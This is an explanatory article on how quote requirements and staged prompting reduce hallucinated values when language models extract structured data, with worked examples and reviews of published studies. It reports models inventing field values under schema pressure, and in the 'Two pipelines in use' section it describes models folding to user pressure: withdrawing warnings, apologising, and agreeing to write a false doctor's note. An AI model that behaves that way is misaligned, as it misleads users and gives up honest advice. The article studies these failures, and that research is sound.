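# Quoted evidence and staged prompting as defences against hallucination when language models extract structured data

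## What goes wrong when a language model fills in a form from a document?

Structured extraction turns a document into a record with fixed fields, such as a table row with one cell for each fact someone wants. Medical reviewers use it to collect sample sizes and outcomes from trial reports, and manufacturers use it to sort warranty claims by type of fault. People long did this by hand or with software trained for one kind of document. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it from a plain-English description of the fields, but they sometimes enter a value that the document does not contain. Two common defences are to make the model quote the passage that supports each value, and to split the job into stages such as finding, extracting and checking.

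The user supplies the document and a *schema*, which lists the fields with a data type and a short description for each. The model returns a record, usually in JSON, a text format of named fields and values that other software can read. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance report on an overheated motor. Suppose a slightly fuller version reads: "On 3 March the motor of pump 7 overheated, reaching 95 °C. The motor of pump 8 stayed at 60 °C. A fitter replaced the motor of pump 7." The schema has four fields for pump 7: date, peak temperature, root cause and repair. The report includes all of these except the root cause, so the correct entry for that field is "unknown". If the model enters "cooling system failure" instead, that is a *hallucinated value*, meaning one that the source does not state, but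 the record is still well formed and the entry looks like any other in the finished table.

### Why an empty field attracts a value

Part of the explanation applies to language models generally. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing.

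Asking a model to fill in a form can itself lead the model to invent information. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by keeping the input and the question fixed and changing only the format of the answer. The inputs were social-media posts with engagement counts but no reply text, so any description of what the replies said had to be invented. GPT-5.5 described the unseen replies in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, never when a JSON schema allowed the value "insufficient evidence", and in all 40 when the schema had required fields and no such option. In that last condition, ten of the thirteen models fabricated a description in every trial. The other three were Claude models: Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the form, Opus 4.8 usually refused, and Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 90% of trials.

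The kind of field also mattered. In a second set of inputs, support tickets for calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 of 20 trials but never invented a customer quotation. Usman thinks this is because a model can write "no quote available" in a free-text field but can't add a disclaimer when choosing from a closed list of moods. When the ticket included the transcript, all four models in this part of the study filled every field correctly. The 100% rate comes from synthetic inputs that Usman built to have no answer, so it measures the pressure to invent one, not how often real tables contain inventions.

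Letting a model enter "not stated" or "unclear" instead of a value helps only if the model uses that option. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 nearly always did, but all nine open-weight models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) fabricated answers in 60 to 100% of trials, even though they could answer "insufficient evidence".

Software can enforce the requirement through constrained decoding, in which the program running the model allows, at each step, only word fragments that keep the output valid under the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* uses this method to guarantee that the model will not omit a required field or enter a value from outside a permitted list, but it does not guarantee that the values are true. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExtractBench* that a model writing freely can skip a difficult field or mark it as empty, while constrained decoding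 forces it to produce every mandatory field. Whoever writes the schema can still allow "empty" as an entry for a mandatory field, and that choice probably matters more to whether the model invents values than the constraint itself does.

Models show the same tendency when they fill in lists from real documents. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models documents that held fewer items than the schema's stated minimum. Showing the models the minimum without enforcing it raised the share of over-long lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. One model listed three requests from an email that contained only one, and the third was the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but the share of true items they missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. Any instruction that makes a model more cautious risks replacing invented items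 with omissions.

### The possible outcomes for one field

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) formally defines most of the outcomes for a system that collects facts about battery-ageing experiments from web pages and papers. Here *v* is the value the model enters, *v*\* is the value in the reference answers, and either can be ⊥, which means "not stated".

| Outcome | Condition | Example for pump 7 |
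|---|---|---|
| Correct extraction | *v* = *v*\* ≠ ⊥ | Peak temperature: 95 °C |
| Incorrect extraction | *v* ≠ *v*\*, neither is ⊥ | Peak temperature: 60 °C |
| Omission | *v* = ⊥, *v*\* ≠ ⊥ | Peak temperature: not stated |
| Correct abstention | *v* = *v*\* = ⊥ | Root cause: not stated |
| Hallucination | *v* ≠ ⊥, *v*\* = ⊥ | Root cause: cooling system failure |

The term "omission" comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who separate it from hallucination because losing true information does different damage downstream from adding false information. Zhu and colleagues do not use the term.

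### Invention and its neighbours

A hallucination in this strict sense is an *invention*, a value the model supplies for a field when the source has none. The model can also enter a wrong value when the source does have an answer. It may misread the answer (59 °C for 95 °C), give the right number in the wrong unit (95 °F), or attach a real value to the wrong item, as when pump 8's temperature ends up in pump 7's record. It may also overgeneralise, entering "repaired" for a motor that the report lists as replaced.

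All of these errors occur in extraction from medical papers. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found that a model gave the share of men in an intervention group as 10%, which was the figure for the whole trial, when the group's figure was 5%. They also found an answer of just "randomized" in place of "1:1 computer-generated list". In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used papers on patients who had had a knee ligament rebuilt twice, and found that the models often assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation.

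A defence that works on one of these errors may do nothing for another. If the model must quote a passage to support each entry, it has no genuine passage to quote for "cooling system failure", but it does have one for pump 8's temperature, even when it has put that temperature in pump 7's record. A quotation can expose a wrong unit if somebody compares it with the entry, but it doesn't help recover a value that the model never looked for.

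In long documents, models may copy real text that doesn't belong in the form much more often than they invent text. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models list the attackers, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques in reports on security incidents, then classified the entries that did not match the reference answers. About 66% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability that played no part in the incident. Another 20% were relevant to the incident but absent from the reference answers, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Language models did the classifying, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but the gap between 66% and 1.2% is wide enough to allow for many misclassifications. The padding that Barali and Paudel observed was similar. When models were shown a minimum number of entries, about 63% of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind,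 and nearly half of all surplus entries would pass a check that the entry occurs in the source.

### How to count the errors

In a hypothetical set of 100 fields, the documents state a value for 80 and nothing for the other 20. A model enters 60 values, of which 54 are right, 2 are wrong, and 4 are hallucinations. It marks the remaining 40 fields "not stated", which is correct for 16 and incorrect for 24.

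*Precision* is the share of entered values that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the values in the sources that the model found. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. *Coverage* is the share of fields for which the system gives a usable answer instead of abstaining, though some evaluations count documents instead of fields. Suppose a stricter prompt turns 10 of the 60 entries into abstentions: all 4 hallucinations and 6 of the correct values.

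| Measure | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54/60 = 0.90 | 48/50 = 0.96 |
| Recall | 54/80 = 0.675 | 48/80 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Coverage | 60/100 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Hallucinations in the 20 unstated fields | 4 | 0 |

The stricter prompt removed every invented value, but F1 fell. The original precision of 0.90 also does not show that the model invented a value in one of every five fields it should have left blank. Precision and recall give no direct credit for correctly leaving a field blank, so F1 alone is not enough to determine whether a method reduces hallucination. Zhu and colleagues instead aim for the highest coverage that keeps the error rate among entered values (10% and 4% in the two columns) within a set limit.

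When a field takes a label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis, evaluators often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, called *macro-F1*. F1 scores of 0.90 on a common diagnosis and 0.50 on a rare one give a macro-F1 of 0.70, no matter how few patients have the rare one.

Reporting is patchy even on basic measures. A review of 117 publications by Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, found that reporting of quantitative results, especially recall, worsened as language models arrived.

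### How large the problem is now

Error rates depend heavily on the field. Megahed and colleagues had four reviewers check the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years that two small language models extracted from 30 car-recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 ratings were "fully correct". The team also asked researchers to check records of the researchers' own papers. In reliability engineering, the "data type" field was at least mostly correct for only 6 of 14 papers. Some of those papers fit none of the available categories, and the team later added a "not applicable" option to the fields that needed one.

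Research papers are harder than recall notices. In April 2025, Li and colleagues ran three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3) on 58 clinical trials and compared the output with a human-compiled reference set. For statistical results, recall ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and the prompt. Of some 22,000 errors, about 88% were missing values, 10% incorrect values, 1.2% overgeneralised entries and 0.7% wrong units. Li and colleagues call every error except a missing value "hallucinated", a much broader definition than the one in *BatteryLake* because it includes numbers that were misread or attached to the wrong item. Inventions therefore made up at most about 12% of the errors counted, but the study did not measure their actual share.

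Newer models do better. Vivekanantha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fill in 48 fields for each of eight papers on the knee operation. Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields (82%), and both were incorrect in 15 (3.9%). Individually, each was fully correct in about 85% of fields and outright incorrect in about 6%. The rest were partly correct, typically because the answer lacked a range or a percentage. The article's headline figure, that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, does not match its table, whose rows add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. One unblinded reviewer graded the answers, and the "incorrect" category again mixes invention with other mistakes.

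A stronger model does not prevent every kind of error. Qian tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a flagship model of autumn 2026, which found 90% of the reference vulnerabilities but had a precision of only about 0.06. The low precision is partly due to strict scoring, because the reference answers list only the main items of each incident. However, the two cheap models in the study did about as well as GPT-6.1-Sol.

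### Where the two defences come from

A *quote requirement* is an instruction to support each value or label with a word-for-word passage from the supplied source. The idea predates its use in form-filling. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to answer a question and then quote a passage from a web page or a document the user had provided. Human raters judged whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The system could also decline to answer. When it skipped the third of questions on which it was least sure, the share of good answers on one question set rose from 80% to 90%. *BatteryLake* uses an ordinary prompt instead of training. The model must give a verbatim quotation for every value or enter "not stated". The quotation must occur in the source,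 and the value must follow from it. Menick and colleagues had already noted that their method, in which the answer came before the quotation, did not guarantee a third property, namely that the quoted evidence was the reason for the answer.

Quoting from a supplied document differs from quoting from memory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-of-Quote Prompting Improves Factuality and Attribution in Multi-Hop and Medical Reasoning*, had models break a question into smaller ones and support each step with a quotation in the style of Wikipedia or PubMed. The models produced these quotations from what they had learned in training, without looking anything up. The quotations need not be verbatim. The method scores them by how much their character sequences overlap with the reference corpus, and retries those with low scores. In extraction, the source document is available, so ordinary code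 can search it for the exact passage.

*Staged prompting* divides extraction into separate steps. Its use with chat models dates from 2023, when *ChatIE* split the job for ChatGPT into two stages, run as turns in a conversation. The first stage asked which types of entity, relation or event a sentence contained. The second asked for the details of each type the model had found, sometimes building on an earlier answer. This order helps with the empty-field problem because, if the first stage correctly finds that a type is absent, the model is never asked to fill in its details. However, if the first stage misses a type, the second never asks about it. *ChatIE* did not use its second stage to check the first. Other early systems, including ChatExtract for materials science and a self-verification method for clinical notes, added stages that check what the model has already extracted.

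## How do quoted evidence and separate stages work in an extraction pipeline?

A pipeline that combines the two defences takes a document through a series of steps. A language model does some of the work and ordinary code does the rest. An invented trial report of two sentences is enough to follow the whole sequence:

> Forty-two patients were randomised; three withdrew. Follow-up was planned at 12 months.

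The schema has four fields: number randomised, number completing, length of follow-up achieved, and funder. The trial report gives the number of patients randomised and two figures from which a reader might work out the number completing. It omits the length of follow-up achieved and the funder.

### From document to record

| Step | Input | Output | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Whole document, field descriptions | Passages likely to bear on each field | Answers overlooked in a long text |
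| Quote | Selected passages, one field description | Exact wording, or "nothing found" | Values with no source |
| Derive | Quote, field description | Value in the right type and unit, or "not stated" | Misread numbers, wrong units |
| Match | Quote, original document | Pass or fail, from ordinary code | Fabricated quotes |
| Judge support | Field description, value, quote | Supported, partly supported or unsupported | Genuine quotes that do not justify the value |
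| Prune | Draft record, results of the checks | Record without the failed entries | Invented or surplus entries in the final table |
| Refer | Failed, conflicting or high-risk entries | A person's correction or confirmation | Mistakes the automatic steps made or could not settle |

Few systems include every step, and many ask for the quote and the value in the same call. One prompt can even hold the whole procedure. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) gave four chat models a published simulation paper and a prompt with an eight-step protocol. They told the models to mark missing or inferred information. In their method, a researcher then corrects the draft. Because the model completes all the steps in one answer, no software can intervene between finding a passage and using it.

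Separate calls allow that intervention but cost more. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal questions from court decisions, used one prompt when the court's reasoning was under 4,100 characters. It split the work for longer judgments because the model's output was unsatisfactory on those with several issues.

Mistakes in selection are the hardest to repair. If the model never receives the words "three withdrew", it may enter 42 for number completing and support it with a genuine quote, and the later automatic steps don't check for missing text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in a system that answers clinical questions from treatment guidelines. Each of their 222 questions came from a known section, and a language model used short summaries of the sections to choose which ones to read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked about four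 sections per question and included the right one 92% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a standard keyword search that returned five sections.

### The sample report, entry by entry

Suppose the model drafts the entries below. The funder appears twice, to show a fabrication from one run and an abstention from another.

| Field | Entry | Quote | In the source? | Justifies the entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
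| Number randomised | 42 | "Forty-two patients were randomised" | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Number completing | 39 | "Forty-two patients were randomised"; "three withdrew" | Yes, both | Only with an assumption | Mark as derived, or refer |
| Follow-up achieved | 12 months | "Follow-up was planned at 12 months" | Yes | No | Remove |
| Funder (run 1) | Medical Research Council | "Funded by the Medical Research Council" | No | Not tested | Remove |
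| Funder (run 2) | Not stated | None | – | – | Keep |

The entry for number randomised is sound, but a poorly written check could reject it. The report spells the number out, so code that searches the quote for the digits "42" will not find them.

The fabricated funder is the easiest error to catch. The quote looks like a sentence from a trial report, but it does not appear in this one, and a few lines of code can confirm that without interpreting the text.

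The entry for follow-up passes the same code check because the report contains the quoted words. Only a judgement about meaning can separate planned follow-up from achieved follow-up. In the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, a language model made that kind of judgement. It was given only the question, the claim and the quotes attached to the claim, and it rated the claim as fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. Withholding the rest of the document matters because a judge that has all of it could find a better passage and approve a value whose own quote does not justify it. The judge does need the field description, because "planned at 12 months" appears to support "12 months" unless the judge is told that the field is for achieved follow-up. In *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for research with neutron beams, people make this judgement, and every extracted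 fact remains a candidate until someone has reviewed it.

The figure of 39 completing patients appears nowhere in the report. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical framework for retrieving facts, offer a useful vocabulary for such cases. A *base* fact has direct support in a source, a *derived* fact follows from base facts under a declared rule, and anything else that a model proposes is a *hypothesis*. Here the rule would be

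number completing = number randomised − number withdrawn,

which holds only if withdrawal was the sole way of not completing. A patient who died or lost touch with the clinic would make 39 wrong. Strictly, that makes 39 a hallucinated value, yet many reviewers would want it in their table. Whoever writes the schema has to decide whether derived values are allowed. If they are, the system must accept more than one quote per value and the judge must read the quotes together, since neither is enough alone.

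Pruning would produce the right answer for the funder, "Not stated", even in the run with the fabrication. Zhu and colleagues do this with code that turns any value whose quote fails the match into an abstention. The same rule would also blank out the correct 42 if the model had slightly misquoted the sentence. A blank can therefore mean either that the source doesn't state the value or that the evidence failed a check, and it helps to record which.

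In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a language model to extract traits such as mature size and toxicity for about 410,000 species, and used code to check the supporting quotes separately. Of 10.8 million candidate entries, the model abstained on 37%, and the code rejected another 9.5% because the quote did not match the source. The source was an encyclopedia written by a language model, so a matching quote shows only that the encyclopedia contains those words.

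Pruning a list means deleting items from it. *From Judgments to Issues* compares the legal references in the model's output with those in the judgment and deletes any that the judgment does not contain.

Referring a decision to a person works best when the person can decide quickly. Zhu and colleagues show the reviewer one row per decision, listing the field, value, quote, source and the model's stated confidence. They set a stricter threshold for fields that identify a dataset, such as battery chemistry, so a person almost always sees those. If a web page and a paper disagree, the reviewer gets both values with their quotes. However, queuing records for review does not ensure that anyone checks them before publication. Wang put four risky kinds of trait, including toxicity to humans and to pets, at the front of the queue, but published all 5.5 million records, with warnings, while they were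 all still awaiting review.

### Checking a quote by code

The simplest verbatim match searches the source for the quote as an exact string. This would reject too many genuine quotes over harmless differences in spacing or punctuation, so most systems remove these differences first, which is called *normalisation*. The version below simplifies the rules that Zhang and colleagues used.

```
normalise(text):
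    convert to a standard Unicode form and to lower case
    replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones
    replace each run of spaces and line breaks with one space

matches(quote, source):
    q = normalise(quote);  s = normalise(source)
    if q is not empty and q occurs in s: return true
    parts = trimmed pieces of q between ellipses, ignoring any under 10 characters
    if there are fewer than 2 parts: return false
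    return true if the parts occur in s in the same order, otherwise false
```

Normalisation should preserve digits and decimal points, or "1.2 months" could match "12 months". The last three lines let a model shorten a passage with an ellipsis, but they also accept some misleading quotes, such as "three withdrew … at 12 months", although the report gives no time for the withdrawals.

The check wrongly rejects several kinds of honest quote:

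- Joined spans. "Forty-two patients were randomised; follow-up was planned at 12 months" uses only the report's words, but it skips two of them without an ellipsis. Asking for a list of separate quotes avoids most of these failures.
- Scanning errors. In one passage that *TASCopilot* quoted, scanning software had turned a decimal point into a colon. A model that copies the mistake passes, while one that quietly corrects it fails. Words hyphenated across a line break cause the same trouble.
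- Tables. Software that converts a PDF to text may output a table as "Randomised Withdrew 42 3". The model quotes "Randomised: 42", which is what the table says to a human reader, and the match fails.
- Escaped characters. JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a string, and a comparison that forgets to remove it will reject the quote.

Looser matching accepts some of these, but also more altered quotes. A tolerance of one or two characters would allow the colon, but also a change from 12 months to 18.

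### Letting code copy the text

Another design avoids the problem by having the model return only a position in the source, from which code copies the passage. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes this design for medical documents. Software splits the documents into paragraph-sized chunks, gives each a unique label, and tells the model to cite labels. The software then discards any quote the model wrote and inserts the text stored under the cited label. If the label does not exist, the citation is invalid.

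For the sample report, the labels could be S1 for the first sentence and S2 for the second. The model would answer "12 months, S2", and the reader would see the true sentence about planned follow-up beside the value. This prevents fabricated quotes and false rejections caused by spacing or scanning errors. But it also removes a way to detect invented values. A model that invents the Medical Research Council might also have invented a sentence to support it, which would have exposed the error. Now it has to cite S1 or S2, which are both genuine, so the error can be caught only by judging whether the cited sentence supports the value.

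Willison (2024) pointed out in a short note, *Deterministic Quoting*, that the model may still pick misleading quotes. In Yeung's preliminary test on 60 questions, the quoted material was relevant 92% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary system without the lookup.

The basic method also has practical limits. It can show only whole chunks, so the relevant clause may be hard to find in a long paragraph. Labels must be chosen carefully when two documents share a title or the collection holds several revisions of one document. Tables also remain hard to handle.

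Extractive systems can select smaller pieces. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a question and a passage from a research paper and label each token (a word or word fragment) as evidence or not. Code converts each run of evidence tokens into start and end character positions and copies the text between them. It drops spans shorter than 10 characters and merges neighbouring spans no more than 20 characters apart.

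On 100 pairs of questions and passages that the team annotated by hand, the small model reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, while the best large language model instructed to return exact text scored 48.7. The small model was also better at returning nothing when a passage was irrelevant. Fifty-three of the passages were irrelevant, and it left 60 empty, while one version of Mistral Small, prompted to gather evidence broadly, left only 35 empty. The small model's precision was still only 65%, so about a third of the words it highlighted were not marked by the annotators, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked. The benchmark covers just 20 questions, and its annotators found relevance hard to judge. The system also returns only evidence, so a separate step is needed to turn "three withdrew" into the number of patients who completed.

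### Two pipelines in use

Quote requirements also appear in the social-science practice of *coding*, in which readers attach labels from a written codebook to interviews or conversations. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, used coding to study how 60 language models behave when a user keeps pressing them to accept a false claim, write something they should refuse, or endorse a bad plan. The codebook had one label for the outcome (held or folded) and 17 for the manner, such as "folded and apologized". Six language models from three vendors labelled every transcript and had to give a verbatim quote for each label. A label counted when at least three of the six applied it, so voting largely took the place of the support judge used in other pipelines.

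In one transcript, a user wants to leave nursing school to run an online shop. GPT-6 Sol warns against it twice, but when the user asks it to be happy for them, it replies, "I'm sorry I kept focusing on the risks". The quote is good evidence of an apology, but it is evidence of folding only because the codebook counts taking back a warning as giving way. Quotes also helped identify when models folded. In the scene where a user wants a false doctor's note, 94% of the folds came in the model's first reply. The label "held" is harder to support with a quote because it describes all of a model's replies, and no single passage can show that the model did not give in later.

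Three people also coded 50 of the transcripts, and Parikh then settled their disagreements. Before that, the people agreed less than the language models did (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the people and 0.66 for the models). The study doesn't report any coding done without the quote requirement, so the quotes may not have contributed to the models' agreement.

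Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, built a pipeline closer to the full sequence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus each filled in 76 fields from Chinese records of shaking tests on a satellite's solar panels. A program then used many of the values to decide where to reduce the shaking. In the version with quotes, code checks that each quote occurs in the records and that the value agrees with the numbers and units in it. If a field that the program needs fails, the software prompts the same model once more with only the part of the records the value came from. Further checks compare the entry with the other model's answer and with the measurement files. If a field still fails, the software stops the run if the program needs that field, and otherwise flags it for an engineer.

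Wu and colleagues found a real error like the "planned at 12 months" example. Qwen-plus entered 65 g as the acceleration at which a test should abort. In the records, 65 g is a limit on the panels' response, and there is no stated abort threshold. The quote passed the basic check because it contained "65 g". Only an extra rule, which required the quote to mention aborting, removed the value. Wu and colleagues finalised such rules after inspecting the errors, so the rules would probably catch fewer errors on new records.

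Quote checks did not catch omissions. When the team deliberately deleted one of the three shaking directions from a list, the remaining quotes were still genuine, so the omission could be found only by comparing the list with the other model's answer or the measurement files. Across ten extractions, the checks also blanked 61 fields, 53 of which had been correct, mostly because the quotes were abbreviated or incomplete.

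With every check and repair applied, all 20 extractions, half of them made without quotes, led to the same test decisions as the reference values. Without any checks, 16 had already done so, and three more differed only by rounding. Only one extraction would have run with seriously wrong values, and it came from the prompt that required quotes. Qwen-plus had copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them as g, making them about ten times too large.

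### Why asking for a quote might help

There are at least four explanations for why a quote requirement might improve the final table, and they predict different results.

Requiring quotes may help by making the model search the document. To quote evidence about withdrawals from a trial, for example, the model has to find the words "three withdrew". Without the requirement, it might answer from a general impression of what such trials report. If this is the main benefit, quoting should help most in long documents, and the model should find more true values as well as invent fewer false ones.

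Another is that the quote conditions the words that follow. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. If *x* is the prompt with the document, *q* the quote and *v* the value, the probability of the pair factorises according to the order in which the model writes them:

- quote first: P(*q* | *x*) × P(*v* | *x*, *q*)
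- value first: P(*v* | *x*) × P(*q* | *x*, *v*)

The value is conditioned on the quote only if the model writes the quote first. If it writes a value such as "12 months" first, it can then only look for a passage that fits. Experimenters can test for this conditioning by swapping the two fields in the schema.

Models that reason before they answer complicate the test, because they may copy out the passage in their reasoning. Wang's output format lists the value before the quote, but the model also produced 1.3 billion tokens of reasoning, in which it could have found the evidence first. Conditioning on a quote can also cause errors. Once a model has written "Follow-up was planned at 12 months", "12 months" is a natural next entry. The copied units in the satellite records may be another example.

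Requiring a quote may also make it easier for the model to abstain, because it gives the model a concrete rule to enter "not stated" when there is nothing to quote. Usman's finding that GPT-5.5 invented customers' moods but not their words fits this explanation. If it is right, the model should fill in fewer fields that the source doesn't state, even if nobody checks the quotes, and coverage should fall.

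Requiring quoted evidence may not change the values the model extracts, and may only let the pipeline filter them afterwards. Accuracy before the checks would then stay the same, while the checks would raise precision and lower recall.

Wu and colleagues scored the output of an ordinary prompt, the output of a prompt that required quotes, and the quoted output after checks, which allows a rough comparison. Requiring quotes changed F1 little by itself. For Qwen-plus, F1 rose on three of the five versions of the records, fell on one and stayed the same on the other, while for DeepSeek it fell on two and stayed the same on the rest. Requiring quotes did stop Qwen-plus from entering the false abort limit on three versions before any check ran, so filtering cannot explain that improvement. After the checks, its precision was 1.0 on all five versions, but its recall fell as low as 0.915, as expected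 from filtering. These results come from single runs, and Qwen-plus changed its answer to one or two fields when the team repeated an identical request. F1 with the ordinary prompt was already 0.98 or higher, so requiring quotes could barely improve it.

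## Does requiring a quote make the extracted answers more accurate?

Requiring a quote does not by itself reliably make a model's answers more accurate. In the most direct test so far, it made no clear difference for two models and made a third less accurate. Discarding answers whose quotes didn't support them usually raised the score, by a lot for one model, but also removed many correct answers.

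### Label alone against label plus quote

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the title and abstract of each of 200 randomised cancer trials, published in six major journals between 2005 and 2023, and asked which patients the trial admitted. The labels were "localized" (cancer that has not spread to distant parts of the body), "metastatic" (cancer that has), "both" and "neither". A model could also answer "unclear".

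One prompt asked for the label only, and the other also asked for a word-for-word quote from the abstract unless the answer was "unclear". Both prompts allowed the model to abstain, so any difference between their results isn't due to permission to leave a field blank. The team ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 at default settings, three times per abstract with each prompt, for a total of 600 answers per model and prompt.

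| Model | Prompt | Coverage | "Unclear" | Invalid | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Label only | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0% | 0.910 | 0.785 |
| | Label and quote | 84.3% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.916 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Label only | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| | Label and quote | 92.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 0.945 | 0.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Label only | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0.828 | 0.785 |
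| | Label and quote | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.777 | 0.725 |

Invalid answers are those that broke the required format. Macro-F1 covers only the runs in which the model gave a label. Accuracy uses the majority answer from the three runs on each trial, and it appears to count abstentions as wrong, because the figures only make sense as shares of all 200 trials. GPT-5.2 and Gemini could therefore gain a little on macro-F1 and lose a little on accuracy by answering less often but slightly better.

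Only Claude's fall in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009, compared with 0.724 for GPT-5.2 and 0.453 for Gemini), and it would remain significant after correcting for three tests. With the quote requirement, GPT-5.2 gave two fewer correct answers, Gemini four fewer and Claude twelve fewer. A sample of 200 trials can easily miss a real change of two or three percentage points, so the requirement could still have a small effect on GPT-5.2 and Gemini in either direction.

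All three models abstained about two percentage points more often when they had to quote. This fits the idea that requiring a quote makes it easier to abstain, but the effect was small. Gemini's coverage fell further than the others' mainly because more of its answers didn't follow the required format.

It is less clear why Claude got worse. Across the models, the most common error was to label a trial "metastatic" when it admitted both groups. Windisch and colleagues accepted only one continuous passage as a quote, and they suggest that this rule may have penalised evidence spread over several places. A trial may mention the two groups in separate sentences, and a model limited to one quote might choose the label that one sentence can support. They did not test this, which would have required allowing two quotes per label.

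The reference labels may also account for part of the fall. The annotators consulted the full articles where necessary, but the models saw only the abstracts. The two annotators initially disagreed on nine trials, and in seven of those the label changed from "metastatic" to "both" because only the full text mentioned the patients with localised disease. A model that answers "metastatic" for such a trial, with a good quote, is marked wrong even though it has read the abstract correctly. If the quote requirement kept Claude closer to the abstract, it could have lowered Claude's score on these trials.

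The study also can't show whether requiring a quote reduces hallucination in the strict sense of inventing values. Every trial had a definite reference label, so "not stated" was never the correct final answer. Some abstracts did not contain enough information, which made "unclear" the right response to the text, but the scoring did not separate those abstentions from needless ones.

### Keeping only the answers with good evidence

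A pipeline can also use the quotes to decide which answers to keep. Windisch and colleagues tried two filters on the same answers.

The first was a verbatim match, which had almost no effect. More than 96% of the quotes from each model appeared in the abstract, and discarding the rest changed macro-F1 by at most 0.003. A wrong label came with a genuine quote in about 20% of Claude's runs, 6% of GPT-5.2's and 5% of Gemini's.

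In the second filter, a language model received only the label and the quote and judged whether the quote was appropriate evidence for the label. Each of the three models judged the answers from all three, so the table gives a range across the judges.

| Model that chose the label | Macro-F1, all answers with quotes | Judged supported | Macro-F1, supported answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.916 | 73.8–78.8% | 0.924–0.947 |
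| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.945 | 48.0–59.0% | 0.932–0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.777 | 67.2–73.5% | 0.856–0.917 |

The article describes the middle column as shares of the predictions that came with a quote, but the numbers fit shares of all 600 runs better. GPT-5.2 gave 506 answers with quotes, and no whole number out of 506 comes to 73.8%, while 443 out of 600 does. If so, the column also shows the coverage that remains after filtering, and judges accepted a larger share of the quotes than the article implies, roughly 88 to 93% for GPT-5.2, 71 to 78% for Claude and 51 to 63% for Gemini.

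Filtering on support raised macro-F1 in eight of the nine combinations of labelling model and judge. Claude gained the most, rising from 0.777 to 0.917 with Gemini as the judge, well above the 0.828 it had reached without quotes. Gemini had little to gain. Even with the most favourable judge, its score rose by only 0.006, while the filter discarded about 200 of its 557 usable answers. Most of the discarded labels must have been right, since the filter rejected at least 27% of all Gemini's runs despite a correct label and a genuine quote.

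In *selective prediction*, a model answers only the cases that pass some test of reliability and leaves the rest to people. This makes sense where a wrong label would be serious and somebody has time to handle the rest. It's unclear whether support is a good test, because the study didn't compare it with other ways of choosing which answers to drop, such as the model's stated confidence. Agreement between repeated runs would have been an easy alternative, but probably a weak one here, because the models mostly repeated their labels (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.83 and 0.97).

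The judges were also language models, and no doctor checked their verdicts. Windisch and colleagues note that a model judging its own quotes will still reject some of them, so a second vendor isn't strictly necessary. But self-judging gave the smallest improvement of the three options for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the largest for Gemini.

The quotes were less stable than the labels. Across repeated runs, quotes from the same model shared about 90% of their words on average for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and 66% for Gemini. A different quote can get a different verdict from the judge, so an answer that passes the filter on one run may fail on the next even though the label hasn't changed.

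### Do quotes help more in long documents?

An abstract is only a few hundred words long, so a model can easily find the relevant sentence. If quoting works by making the model search the text, it should help more with longer texts. Several studies suggest that it does, but each has a flaw that makes its evidence inconclusive.

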